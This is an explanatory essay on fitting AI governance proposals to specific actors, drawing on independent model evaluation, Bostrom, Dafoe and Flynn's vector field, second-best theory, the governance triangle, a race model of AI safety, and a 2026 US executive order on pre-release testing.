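# Matching AI governance proposals to the actors who would carry them out

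## What does it mean to fit a governance proposal to an actor?

AI governance is the work of steering how people build, test, release and use artificial intelligence, through means such as laws, company rules, industry agreements, grants and published research. People who write about the subject mostly propose things that should happen as AI systems grow more capable, but many don't say who should do them. This matters because governments, companies, charitable foundations and research centres have very different powers. A proposal that suits one of them may be impossible or pointless for another.

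Take a proposal that had wide support by the end of 2026: outsiders should test a dangerous AI model before its developer releases it.

This requires a legislature to pass a law, set up a regulator and provide money. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before the US Congress in December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Government staff would do the testing under the SAFE AI Act, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts leave it to independent organisations. A draft bill that ArcaMax covered in June would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, along with technical hires for the federal testing centre. Votes may be harder to find than money. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder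 the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Carrying out a law would also require enough testers. Another bill, from Rep. Josh Gottheimer, would send models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, with a possible 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. With too few testers, the mandatory review would become just a wait of a month or two.

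A company can agree to independent evaluation without anyone else's vote, but it has to give outsiders access and accept some loss of secrecy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has started to give staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI replied that it wanted no approval rights over the full text of reports. Any such agreement covers only the company's own models.

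A foundation can fund the people who test AI models, though it has no models to give them access to and no power to make developers open theirs. Most of the testers are nonprofits, and "the problem, as always, is money", a computer scientist says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic pays directly for the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A donor with no stake in the developer can provide that funding without making the nonprofits depend on the company they test.

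The research centre supplies the people who know how to run the tests. That makes it an external evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models, rather than an external auditor, which checks whether the developer's controls and claims hold. But the centre lacks employee-level access to the developer and cannot grant it to itself. That access matters because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, tests on the finished model come too late, since some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is still using the model in-house. The centre also can't do much about a bad result on its own. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior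 without a complementary suite of tools".

### The vector field

The general point behind this example comes from the closing paragraphs of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020). The paper asks what good governance would look like if machine superintelligence, meaning general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities, arrived this century. It assumes superintelligence and does not argue that it is coming. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote a first version in 2016.

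The first difficulty for Bostrom and colleagues was that people disagree about values. They asked in which direction people with many different starting views should all move, given the facts of the situation, rather than defending one moral or political standard or working out what each of several standards implies. The name comes from mathematics, where a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political and moral positions, and each arrow shows how someone at that point should shift policy if superintelligence is on the way.

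They put it as a schema. Let X be the emphasis you think a state should give to some goal today, such as economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. Under Y, you should give the goal emphasis f(X), where f is some fairly simple function that depends on Y. The simplest f adds a fixed amount, so an egalitarian and a libertarian would both raise their emphasis on equality by the same amount and remain as far apart as before. A more complicated f might change what equality means, because some kinds of inequality would stop mattering and others would start to matter.

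The paper estimates that the world economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings, before 5% of its output could give every person $40,000 a year plus futuristic healthcare. Today a government that cares only a little about global poverty may balk at the cost of ending it, but at that level of wealth a little care would be enough. People with very different values of X could therefore end up backing much the same income floor, and the arrow would fail to move only someone whose X is exactly zero. The argument works for an income floor because money can provide one. It is much less useful for disputes over who holds power, which growth can't settle.

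According to the paper, the method would fail if superintelligence had a different and peculiar implication for each ideology. In that case, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table", and analysts would again have to argue over standards one at a time. The paper claims that there are enough shared patterns to avoid this, and groups them into four sets of desiderata, or desirable qualities of a policy, twelve in all.

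- Efficiency covers progress towards safe superintelligence and its benefits, good safety techniques in the hands of cautious developers, drastic stabilising measures if the world would otherwise fail catastrophically to coordinate, and a path without too much turbulence.
- Allocation asks for a share of the benefits for everybody who bears the risk, at least a small provision for the many values that are cheap to satisfy, and enough continuity to keep wealth and power from concentrating or changing hands more than necessary.
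- Population concerns digital minds: preventing the mistreatment of any that are sentient, and coordinating the creation of new beings so that mass copying does not drag down living standards or swamp elections.
- Process asks for decision-makers with wisdom and technical understanding who can think from first principles, for speed (or else the ability to slow AI development down to the speed of politics), and for rules that can adapt.

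### From a direction to a plan

An arrow in the vector field shows which way an actor should lean, but not what the actor should do next. Bostrom and colleagues address that only at the end of their paper. By "policy proposals" they mean the plans of private actors as well as official documents, so the desiderata also apply to corporations, research funders and research centres. They write that concrete proposals would "probably need to be relativised to specific actors", and that the best plan varies with the "capacities, resources, and political constraints" of the actor carrying it out. An actor may also have preferences that the vector field doesn't capture, and a proposal has to accommodate those to have a chance of being accepted.

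Here, a policy is any plan of action on AI, public or private, and an actor is any body that can adopt a governance plan. The most important actors are governments, companies (above all frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability), funders, and research centres. Groups of these can also be actors. Treating such a body as one agent is a convenient simplification. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points out that diplomats deal with governments as single actors, although internal coalitions and bureaucracies produce the decisions. Congress is another example, since only one of the three testing bills had a Republican sponsor.

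Capacity is what an actor can carry out, given its legal powers, expertise, staff and access. Resources are the money, computing power and time it can spend. An actor can have resources without capacity. A rich foundation cannot compel a test, and Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, which a grant alone would not fix. A political constraint is a limit set by those whose consent the actor needs, such as voters, legislators, shareholders, donors or rivals. It differs from political will, which is how much cost or delay the people in charge will themselves accept to reduce risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national efforts, lists resource investment, willingness to govern and implementation capacity separately, and judges them by things an outsider can check, such as public budgets and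 published inspection reports. This approach seems right, because an actor's own account of its limits is not neutral evidence.

People disagree about which of these is the biggest constraint. *The Last Vote* (2025) lists four reasons why comprehensive AI governance cannot arrive all at once: the public pays little attention to systemic risks before a crisis, agencies lack technical capacity, industry resists, and rules made without first consulting the people affected lack legitimacy. It concludes that the main barrier is political economy, not technical feasibility. That is plausible for passing a law, but Gottheimer's point about clearances and staff suggests that lack of capacity can be just as big a barrier to running the tests afterwards.

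The closing claim is in tension with the purpose of the vector field, which was to get around differences in what actors value. The last paragraph reintroduces differences between actors. Most of these are differences in means, which don't harm the method. For example, two governments can share an arrow and still need separate plans because only one has a working regulator. Differences in preferences are more of a problem, because if each actor's particular wishes decide what it will accept, we need the lookup table again.

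Anthropic's draft of a federal law is an example of a policy proposal written by a private actor. Under the draft, as summarized in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers. The government could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The draft would also override some state AI laws, whereas the three congressional bills leave stronger state laws alone. All four texts favor outside testing, and Anthropic's also includes terms that a company might be expected to want.

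Bostrom and colleagues give no method for fitting proposals to particular actors, and they say that concrete proposals are a task for further research. They come closest in a footnote on global coordination, which recommends that scholars and philanthropists invest in understanding global governance, that policymakers get practice by solving the coordination problems they already have, and that international forums give more thought to hypothetical ones. The advice is sensible, but the footnote doesn't show how to derive similar recommendations in other cases.

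Two gaps seem especially serious. The first is whether to treat a constraint as fixed. Hashim and colleagues call it a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" that none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so a proposal designed for the politics of early 2026 might have asked for too little by December. The second is who decides what an actor is able to do. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators with employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell short of the pledge. A company in that position can always attribute the shortfall to practical limits, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company was unable or unwilling to do more.

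### Racing, and the word "we"

Some plans fail because of what others would do, even when the actor has the means, the money and the will to carry them out. Imagine two developers with models nearly ready, and outside tests that take three months. Skipping the tests lets a developer take customers from a rival that waits and avoid losing them to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to skip whatever the other does. The result is two untested models, which both developers may have wanted to avoid. This is a collective action problem, in which each gains by racing but all lose if all race. Bostrom and colleagues, who cite a 2016 formal model of such a race, expect it to reduce spending on safety research, willingness to delay for testing, and the use of safety methods that make a system slower or weaker.

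The problem changes with the actor. A company that waits three months for tests may lose business if it acts alone, but the loss is much smaller if a group of companies all wait. That smaller loss is one attraction of self-governance, meaning rules that private actors set for themselves, alone or together, without legal compulsion. A legislature can impose the wait on every developer in its territory at once, though its country may then lose business to countries that don't require the wait.

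A plan addressed to everybody overlooks how actors differ in their powers and incentives. Chesterman (2026) makes this complaint in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. Chesterman counted over 400 uses of the word "we" in the book, which runs to more than 600 pages. He writes that the word begins as shorthand and soon becomes a call to action: "we" must get AI governance right. But showing why "we" need it does not explain why those who hold power would create it. States can regulate markets, control strategic inputs such as advanced chips, and impose costs on firms. A few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman worries that these powers differ in kind, and that their holders may have little incentive to use them towards a common end.

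Maas can reply that he set out to supply tools and said he was not offering a blueprint. The complaint also applies to Bostrom and colleagues, whose twelve desiderata mostly don't specify who should act and never name a particular body. Safety techniques "are developed", and stabilisation "is undertaken in time to avert catastrophe", with a feasible option for "some actor or actors". Leaving the actor open was reasonable because they wanted to stay neutral between readers, and they acknowledge the work this left undone in their closing paragraphs.

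Naming an actor in a proposal does not ensure that the actor will carry it out. Chesterman's example is the Global Digital Compact, which the member states of the United Nations adopted in 2024. The states committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, including human rights law, but they only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

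## How do capacity and constraints change which policy is best?

An actor choosing between proposals has to consider how likely each one is to get through and how well it would work in practice, as well as how good it would be if everything went to plan. The simplest way to combine these is to multiply them:

expected value = chance of adoption × chance of good execution × value if executed well

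Political constraints mostly affect the chance of adoption. Capacity and resources mostly affect the chance of good execution.

Suppose a government has two options (the numbers here are invented). A release licence, which would stop developers from releasing a powerful model until a regulator approves it, is worth 100 if it works. A disclosure rule, which would only make developers publish their test results, is worth 30. The legislature is unlikely to pass the licence, and the regulator doesn't have enough experts to run it. The disclosure rule would be easier to pass and to run.

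| Proposal | Adoption | Good execution | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release licence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| Disclosure rule | 0.6 | 0.9 | 30 | 16.2 |
| Release licence after an incident and a hiring drive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 100 | 36 |

At first the rule scores more than three times as high as the licence. Then an AI model causes a public incident, legislators become more willing to act, and the regulator hires its experts. The licence now scores 36, which puts it ahead of the rule. It stays ahead even if the incident also makes the rule more popular, because the rule can't score more than its full value of 30.

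Hiring alone would raise the licence's score to 9, which is not enough to beat the rule, but the incident alone would raise it to 20, which is. Hiring therefore looks optional.

That dangerous conclusion comes from a flaw in the formula, which gives a botched policy a value of zero. A regulator without enough experts might approve a dangerous model, and customers might then trust the model because of the approval. Suppose a botched licence does 40 points of harm and a botched disclosure rule does 5. For each proposal, we now subtract the harm times the chance of bad execution before multiplying by the chance of adoption. After the incident but without the hiring, the licence scores 0.4 × (50 − 20) = 12, and the rule scores 0.6 × (27 − 0.5) = 15.9, so the government should still choose the rule. With the hiring, the licence scores 34.4. If the chance of good execution were below about 29%,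 the licence would do more harm than good on average, and a higher chance of adoption would increase the expected harm.

The formula also leaves out effects on other actors. A licence might push developers to release their models from another country, or it might give other governments a design to copy. And the three factors aren't independent. Sponsors often win votes by weakening a bill, which raises the chance of adoption but lowers the bill's value. A legislature that acts in a hurry after an incident may pass a law that nobody can implement. Since the inputs are guesses, the formula is more useful for finding which guess a decision depends on than for producing a score.

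The inputs also depend on the actor. When a company sets rules for its own models, the chance of adoption may be close to 1, but the value is smaller. A foundation can only try to improve these inputs for the government, for example by paying to train experts.

### Why part of an ideal plan can be worse than none

The model treats each proposal as a single item, but most plans have several parts, and an actor can often manage only some of them. Carrying out as many parts as possible can backfire, as economists have known since Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published *The General Theory of Second Best* in 1956. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that if an economy violates two or more of the conditions for efficiency, removing one violation may not help, and adding another may even be an improvement.

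Suppose a monopoly makes a product that pollutes. The price buyers will pay starts at $40 and falls by $1 with every unit sold. Each unit costs $10 to make and does $12 of harm to the neighbours. The ideal policy is to break up the monopoly and tax the pollution at $12 a unit.

- If the government does nothing, the monopolist makes only 15 units to keep the price up. The net benefit to everybody, after costs and pollution, is about $158.
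- If it only breaks up the monopoly, output doubles to 30 and the benefit falls to $90. The monopoly was keeping down the pollution as well as the supply.
- If it only taxes the pollution, output falls to 9 and the benefit is about $122.
- If it does both, output is 18 and the benefit is $162.

Either half of the ideal plan does more harm than doing nothing.

Rep. Gottheimer's bill for mandatory government reviews could go wrong in a similar way. If there were too few testers, developers covered by the bill would face delays with no benefit while other developers carried on. This might well be worse than no bill, unless embarrassment over missed deadlines led Congress to pay for more testers.

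The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the ideal nor the second-best outcome is achievable, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is still the best policy in quite general circumstances. Lipsey's *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) disputes this and restates the original theory's finding that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context. His *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007) objects more broadly to rules for piecemeal improvement, because the models behind them often contain false assumptions and only a few of the distortions found in a real economy. Practical advice, he writes, requires "more parochial objective functions than community welfare", meaning narrower goals than the good of everybody. This economic argument is close to the idea that a proposal has to be fitted to an actor.

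*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* is much more critical of the theory, describing it as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The criticism has some merit, because a policymaker who learns the theorem knows that a partial reform may backfire but not whether a particular one will. The factory example had an answer only because all its numbers were available, and nobody has such numbers for AI policy. Even so, the theorem gives an actor good reason to ask what the missing part of a plan was for before going ahead with the rest.

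*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the point from policies to the principles behind them. If this is right, the twelve desiderata of Bostrom and colleagues don't work as a checklist, because a proposal that meets eleven of them isn't necessarily better than one that meets eight. For example, they want decision-makers to be fast, wise and technically competent, but speed may be a bad thing where the competence is missing.

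### What capacity consists of

A single number for the chance of good execution obscures the different kinds of capacity that execution depends on. Xun Wu, M. Ramesh and Michael Howlett, in *Policy capacity* (2015), divide capacity into three kinds of skill. Analytical capacity is the ability to understand a problem and work out what would help. Operational capacity is the ability to organise people and money to carry out that work. Political capacity is the ability to win and keep support. Each can belong to individual officials, organisations or the wider system, which makes nine combinations.

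A release licence would need several kinds of capacity. Someone at the regulator has to understand the test results, the regulator needs a procedure for acting on them, and universities or companies have to train enough people to do the job. Being strong in one of these only partly makes up for being weak in another. A regulator could hire fifty excellent engineers and still fail because their security clearances take a year, or because the next government cuts its budget.

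In the expected-value model, political capacity mainly raises the chance of adoption (and later protects the policy from repeal), while operational capacity raises the chance of good execution. Analytical capacity affects how good the estimates are. A shortage of it is a particular problem because an actor that doesn't understand AI is also likely to misjudge how well it could regulate AI.

Capacity has no standard scale. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity*, which surveys work in political science, public administration and policy studies, finds that researchers define and measure capacity inconsistently, using many rival concepts such as state capacity, administrative capacity and bureaucratic capacity. A government therefore couldn't look up figures like the 0.5 and 0.9 in the example, but it can count how many qualified testers it employs and how many reviews they finish in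 a month.

### The governance triangle

Few actors have every kind of capacity, so actors often have to share the work. The best-known account of who can contribute what comes from outside AI. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010), Abbott and Snidal study voluntary standards for international business, mostly on labour, human rights and the environment. They place these schemes on a "governance triangle" whose corners are states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), a label they use broadly to include unions, charities and socially responsible investors. Their chapter *The Governance Triangle* (2009) describes the triangle more fully.

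The more say a group has in running a scheme, the closer the scheme is to that group's corner of the triangle. One group dominates in three of the triangle's seven zones, two groups share control in another three, and all three groups share control in the middle zone. Responsible Care, which the chemical industry set up after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, is in the firms' corner. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, is between firms and NGOs. The Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds is in the middle.

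According to Abbott and Snidal, effective regulation requires four competencies: expertise, operational capacity (including resources), independence from the regulated firms, and representativeness, meaning that the people in charge reflect the range of interests at stake. No group has all four when regulating across borders.

| Group | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Knowledge of the business, management | Not independent, and represent narrow economic interests |
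| NGOs | Knowledge of values and norms, ability to mobilise the public, independence | Little business knowledge, management capacity or money; others often dispute whom they represent |
| States | Most competencies at home | Limited knowledge of business practices and less authority abroad; may put national interests first |
| International organisations | Often more independent and representative than single states | Limited authority, money and management capacity |

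Making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions call for different competencies. Writing a testing rule for AI would take technical expertise, and the rule-makers would have to be representative enough for people outside the industry to accept the result. Implementation happens mostly inside the developer, so it depends on the developer's managers. Monitoring and judging compliance call for independence above all, so the company best placed to implement a rule may be the worst one to judge whether it has done so. Imposing sanctions requires power over the developer. A state can fine it or block a release, whereas an NGO can usually only damage its reputation.

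Involving more kinds of actors can make a governance scheme more capable, but it also makes agreement harder. Abbott and Snidal find that schemes run jointly by firms and NGOs have a better mix of competencies than schemes run by either alone, though mutual suspicion slows bargaining. Schemes that also include states should work best in theory, but there are few of them, and some were temporary or weak.

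When there are many separate schemes, firms can choose the one with the easiest requirements, which gives rival schemes a reason to lower their standards. Abbott and Snidal see this incentive in forestry, where industry-backed labels compete with the Forest Stewardship Council. External evaluators of AI could face the same pressure if developers pick their own. Coverage is also uneven. Campaigners target clothing brands and big retailers, which care about their reputation, and mostly leave makers of plain hardware alone. An AI developer that sells to the public would be easier to shame than one that sells only to other businesses.

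States can help without doing everything themselves, an approach Abbott and Snidal call "orchestration". It can be forceful or gentle. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, requires borrowers to meet environmental and labour standards. The US Labor Department took a gentler approach in the 1990s, when it brought clothing companies, unions and NGOs together to work on a code. A government that can't yet run an AI licensing system could still convene developers and evaluators, or make safety tests a condition of its own contracts.

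But relying on others means giving up some control. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argue in *The governor's dilemma* that nobody can govern alone, and that the most competent helpers are the hardest to control because the governor needs what they contribute. They also argue that tight control makes helpers less competent. A regulator that leaves all its testing to the two or three organisations able to do it would have trouble dismissing them.

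Abbott and Snidal write that developed states have most of the competencies for domestic regulation. This seems less true of AI, where much of the knowledge is inside a few companies. Gorwa (2019) applies their triangle to social media and other online platforms in *The platform governance triangle*. He finds that success depends on the actors' competencies, but also on struggles over legitimacy and on who has power over whom. A scheme with the right mix of skills can still fail if one member can ignore the others.

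Abbott and Snidal also separate two problems that people often confuse. For a technical standard such as the shape of a plug, each firm has more reason to join as others join. But a firm may do best by staying out of pollution or labour standards while its rivals comply. AI safety can resemble the second problem, especially when developers are racing each other.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models how such a race affects safety. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The chance of disaster depends only on the winning team's level of safety and equals 1 − s for that team.

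A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose team A is ahead of team B by 0.3 in capability, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know this. If both take full precautions, A wins, there is no disaster, and B gets 0.5. But B can do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would let it overtake A and give it a nearly 70% chance of getting 1. A's precautions would then achieve nothing directly, since A would no longer be the winner, and there would be about a 30% chance of disaster.

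A can retake the lead by cutting its own safety a little, B can respond, and so on until A's safety reaches 0.6. To overtake A from there, B would have to cut its safety below 0.3, and a 30% chance of getting 1 is no better for B than a 60% chance of getting 0.5. A therefore wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In this two-team version, the winner's safety equals the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race between hostile teams is the most dangerous kind.

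B loses this race anyway, but it would be better off if it could promise full precautions and A believed it. A could then take full precautions too, and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. But once A relies on the promise, B gains by breaking it, so a promise from the team that is behind could remove the danger entirely only if something makes it binding.

With the same numbers, regulating only one team can make disaster more likely. Suppose A's government requires a safety level of at least 0.8, and B is in another country. B can now win with a safety level of just under 0.5, and prefers this to letting A win. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%, even though the rule made A safer. This is another example of the theory of the second best. If the rule covered both teams, B could not lower its safety level enough to overtake A, so A could take full precautions and still win, and the chance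 of disaster would fall to zero. Requiring full precautions of A alone would give a 30% chance of disaster, which is better than 40%, but B would win, which A's government might not accept.

These percentages should not be taken literally, because the model assumes one winner, one decisive moment, and precautions that always slow a team down. Real developers release a series of AI systems and can learn from mistakes. Some customers will also pay for a safer or more reliable product, and developers have less reason to cut safety where it helps them sell. But the model still shows why the value of restraint depends on how close the rivals are and whether the same rule binds them, neither of which a developer can settle alone.

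### Does tailoring excuse inaction?

Limited capacity and competitive pressure give a reluctant actor plausible excuses. A government that has refused for years to hire staff can say it doesn't have enough people to run a licensing scheme. A company can say that its rivals would overtake it, while lobbying against a law that would bind those rivals too. Constraints like these are partly chosen. If advisers accept them and recommend a modest plan that requires little capacity, nobody will build any, and next year's advice will be just as modest.

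The usual reply is that building capacity and changing constraints are policies too, so they belong on the list of options. The expected-value model can include them. Suppose the hiring drive takes a year, so the government has to start before it knows whether there will be an incident, and the chance of an incident is 20%. If there is no incident, the licence scores 8.6 even with the new experts, and the government still prefers the disclosure rule at 15.9. If there is an incident, the experts allow the government to choose a licence worth 34.4 instead, a gain of 18.5. The hiring drive is therefore worth 3.7 points on average, and the government should go ahead if the drive's cost, measured on the same scale, is lower than that. It can pass the disclosure rule in the meantime. The advice from Bostrom and colleagues to practise on today's coordination problems follows much the same logic,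 since experience is hard to gain quickly.

In other fields, international organizations have treated capacity as something to build. The UN Environment Programme helped develop a shared standard for organic products in East Africa, and the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation run a joint programme that helps suppliers implement labour standards. Abbott and Snidal also suggest that voluntary programmes can prepare the way for stricter rules, because firms set up systems to comply and pressure grows on those that stay out.

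But they also report that firms and industry groups create schemes to pre-empt or shape stricter regulation. So a modest plan can lead to a stronger one or take its place. A regulator might learn how to read test results by administering the disclosure rule, or legislators might use the rule to claim that they have dealt with the problem. If passing the rule halved the licence's chance of adoption after an incident, from 0.4 to 0.2, the licence would score only 17.2 in that case, barely more than the rule. Anyone who recommends a modest plan as a first step should have some reason to think that the next step will follow.

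The reply also doesn't work for an actor's own reluctance. A company might give a three-month testing delay a 10% chance of adoption because its executives don't want one. The delay then gets a low score, and the executives conclude that it isn't worth adopting, which is circular. An outside adviser may reasonably treat the executives' reluctance as a fact, but the executives can't, because the decision is theirs. When an actor uses the model on itself, the chance of adoption should reflect only the consent it needs from others, such as shareholders or legislators.

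To tell a real limit from reluctance, as in the dispute over OpenAI's evaluators, outsiders can check whether the actor is trying to loosen the constraint it complains about. If it isn't, it probably prefers to keep the constraint. A regulator that says it has too few testers should have asked for money to hire more. A company that says it can't wait for tests unless its rivals also wait should be willing to publicly name the rivals that would have to agree, and to support a law that covers them all.

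Some constraints can't be changed in the time available for a decision. Training specialists takes years, and a government may have only months before a dangerous model is ready. A small country can't gain legal power over a foreign developer by hiring more staff. Actors facing such limits have to plan around them, even if they or their predecessors could have addressed them earlier.

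## What can the US and Chinese governments do, and what limits them?

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, which gives those two governments powers over AI that no other actor has. Each government can force a developer to hand over information, block the release of a model, and test models using secrets that only its intelligence agencies hold. It can also decide who may buy the chips and raw materials that its country exports. Both governments spend money on AI systems, can tax the companies that make them, and could sign a treaty with each other.

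A government may have a power in principle that the people in office cannot use soon. In the US, each power needs a different mix of law, staff and consent.

| Power | Law | Staff | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel information | New statute, or a stretch of emergency powers | People who can judge safety reports | Congress, for anything lasting |
| License or block a release | New statute | Testers and lawyers | Congress and the president |
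| Control chip exports | Existing export law | Investigators at home and abroad | The president, and allies that make chip equipment |
| Test with classified knowledge | None, if the developer agrees | Specialists with security clearances | The developer |
| Buy AI on conditions | Existing procurement law | Contract officers who understand AI | Congress, for the money |
| Tax | New statute | Tax officials | Congress and the president |
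| Make a treaty | The Constitution | Diplomats and technical experts | Two-thirds of the Senate, and the other country |

A US president can test AI models, buy AI systems and control chip exports without a new law. It is less clear whether a president can also force companies to hand over information. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supplies, to make developers report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, so the reporting requirement lasted little more than a year.

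### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration had consistently resisted proposals that might slow AI down. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it changed course after developers built models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The change nearly failed on 21 May, when Trump abruptly called off the signing of an executive order on AI. He said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the US lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed a revised version in private twelve days later.

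The order sets up a process with several steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), two other agencies and White House officials get 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests of how well a model can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the NSA has the final say on which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The government has to protect the developer's trade secrets.
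4. The developer and the government can together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who then get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.
5. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for flaws in widely used software and the distribution of patches.

Some accounts, including NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), describe the 30 days as ending at the public release. But BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares the signed order with the May draft, describes them as ending when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. If BGR is right, the public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners' early access begins after that period.

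Participation is voluntary at every step. The order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licences, permits or clearance before release, so if the NSA finds that a model is extremely good at hacking, the order gives it no way to stop the developer from releasing it. The main benefit of the 30 days is time to find and patch flaws before attackers can use the model. This helps much more against hacking than against biological weapons, because a month is too short to make people immune to a new pathogen.

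The NSA decides which models the framework covers by testing them, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. If the developer doesn't, the government has to guess whether the framework covers the model.

Although participation is voluntary, the Mondaq briefing suggests that it may be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny from the national security agencies. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says it may become an industry norm. Both predictions were made in June by law firms that advise AI companies. They are plausible for a developer that wants government contracts, but less so for one that does most of its business elsewhere.

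### Which limits came from capacity and which from politics

One way to separate the two is to ask what would have been different if the government had employed far more AI experts in May 2026.

The NSA's role might have been smaller, but the government gave the job to the experts it had. The agency already employs people with security clearances who know how to break into computer systems, and few civilian offices do. Available expertise also helps explain the benchmark's narrow focus on hacking. To test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, the government would need biologists with clearances and access to the model, and the NSA isn't the obvious place to find them. A recent scare about hacking, with no similar scare about biology, must have helped narrow the focus too. Secrecy is also practical, because a public benchmark would show attackers what the government knows and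 let developers train their models to do well on it.

The May draft allowed a window of up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR. The signed order allows 30. This cut reflects politics rather than a shortage of testers. A shortage would have required a longer window, and the government could not have hired enough people in twelve days to do three months' work in one month. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* traces the withdrawal of the earlier version to concerns about US competitiveness.

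The order is voluntary for two reasons. A president generally can't create a licensing system by executive order without authority from Congress, so the order would probably have been voluntary whatever Trump wanted. Trump also seems to have opposed licensing, since the order includes a clause refusing it that he didn't need. The clause looks meant to reassure the industry and tell agencies not to let the scheme grow.

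Neither explanation fits the choice of the Treasury to lead the clearinghouse very well. Commentators cited in the Mondaq briefing point out that neither AI nor cybersecurity is among the Treasury's core competencies. The Treasury does know the banks, which are an obvious target for hackers, but another body already shares threat information among banks, and it isn't clear how the clearinghouse will fit with it.

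### The civilian testing centre and Congress

The US government's civilian testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the agencies that the June order tells to work on the benchmark. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and can't require them to give it access. The order expands federal hiring in cybersecurity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026), but that won't supply the other specialists a broader testing programme would need.

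The draft bill to authorise $100 million a year for federal testing would help, though less than it appears to, because an authorisation is only permission to spend. Congress has to provide the money in a separate spending law every year, and it often provides less than it authorised.

None of the bills for mandatory safety reviews had become law by early December 2026. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democratic majorities that arrive in January will make it easier to get hearings and votes, but a bill will still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, which would take a lot of Republicans.

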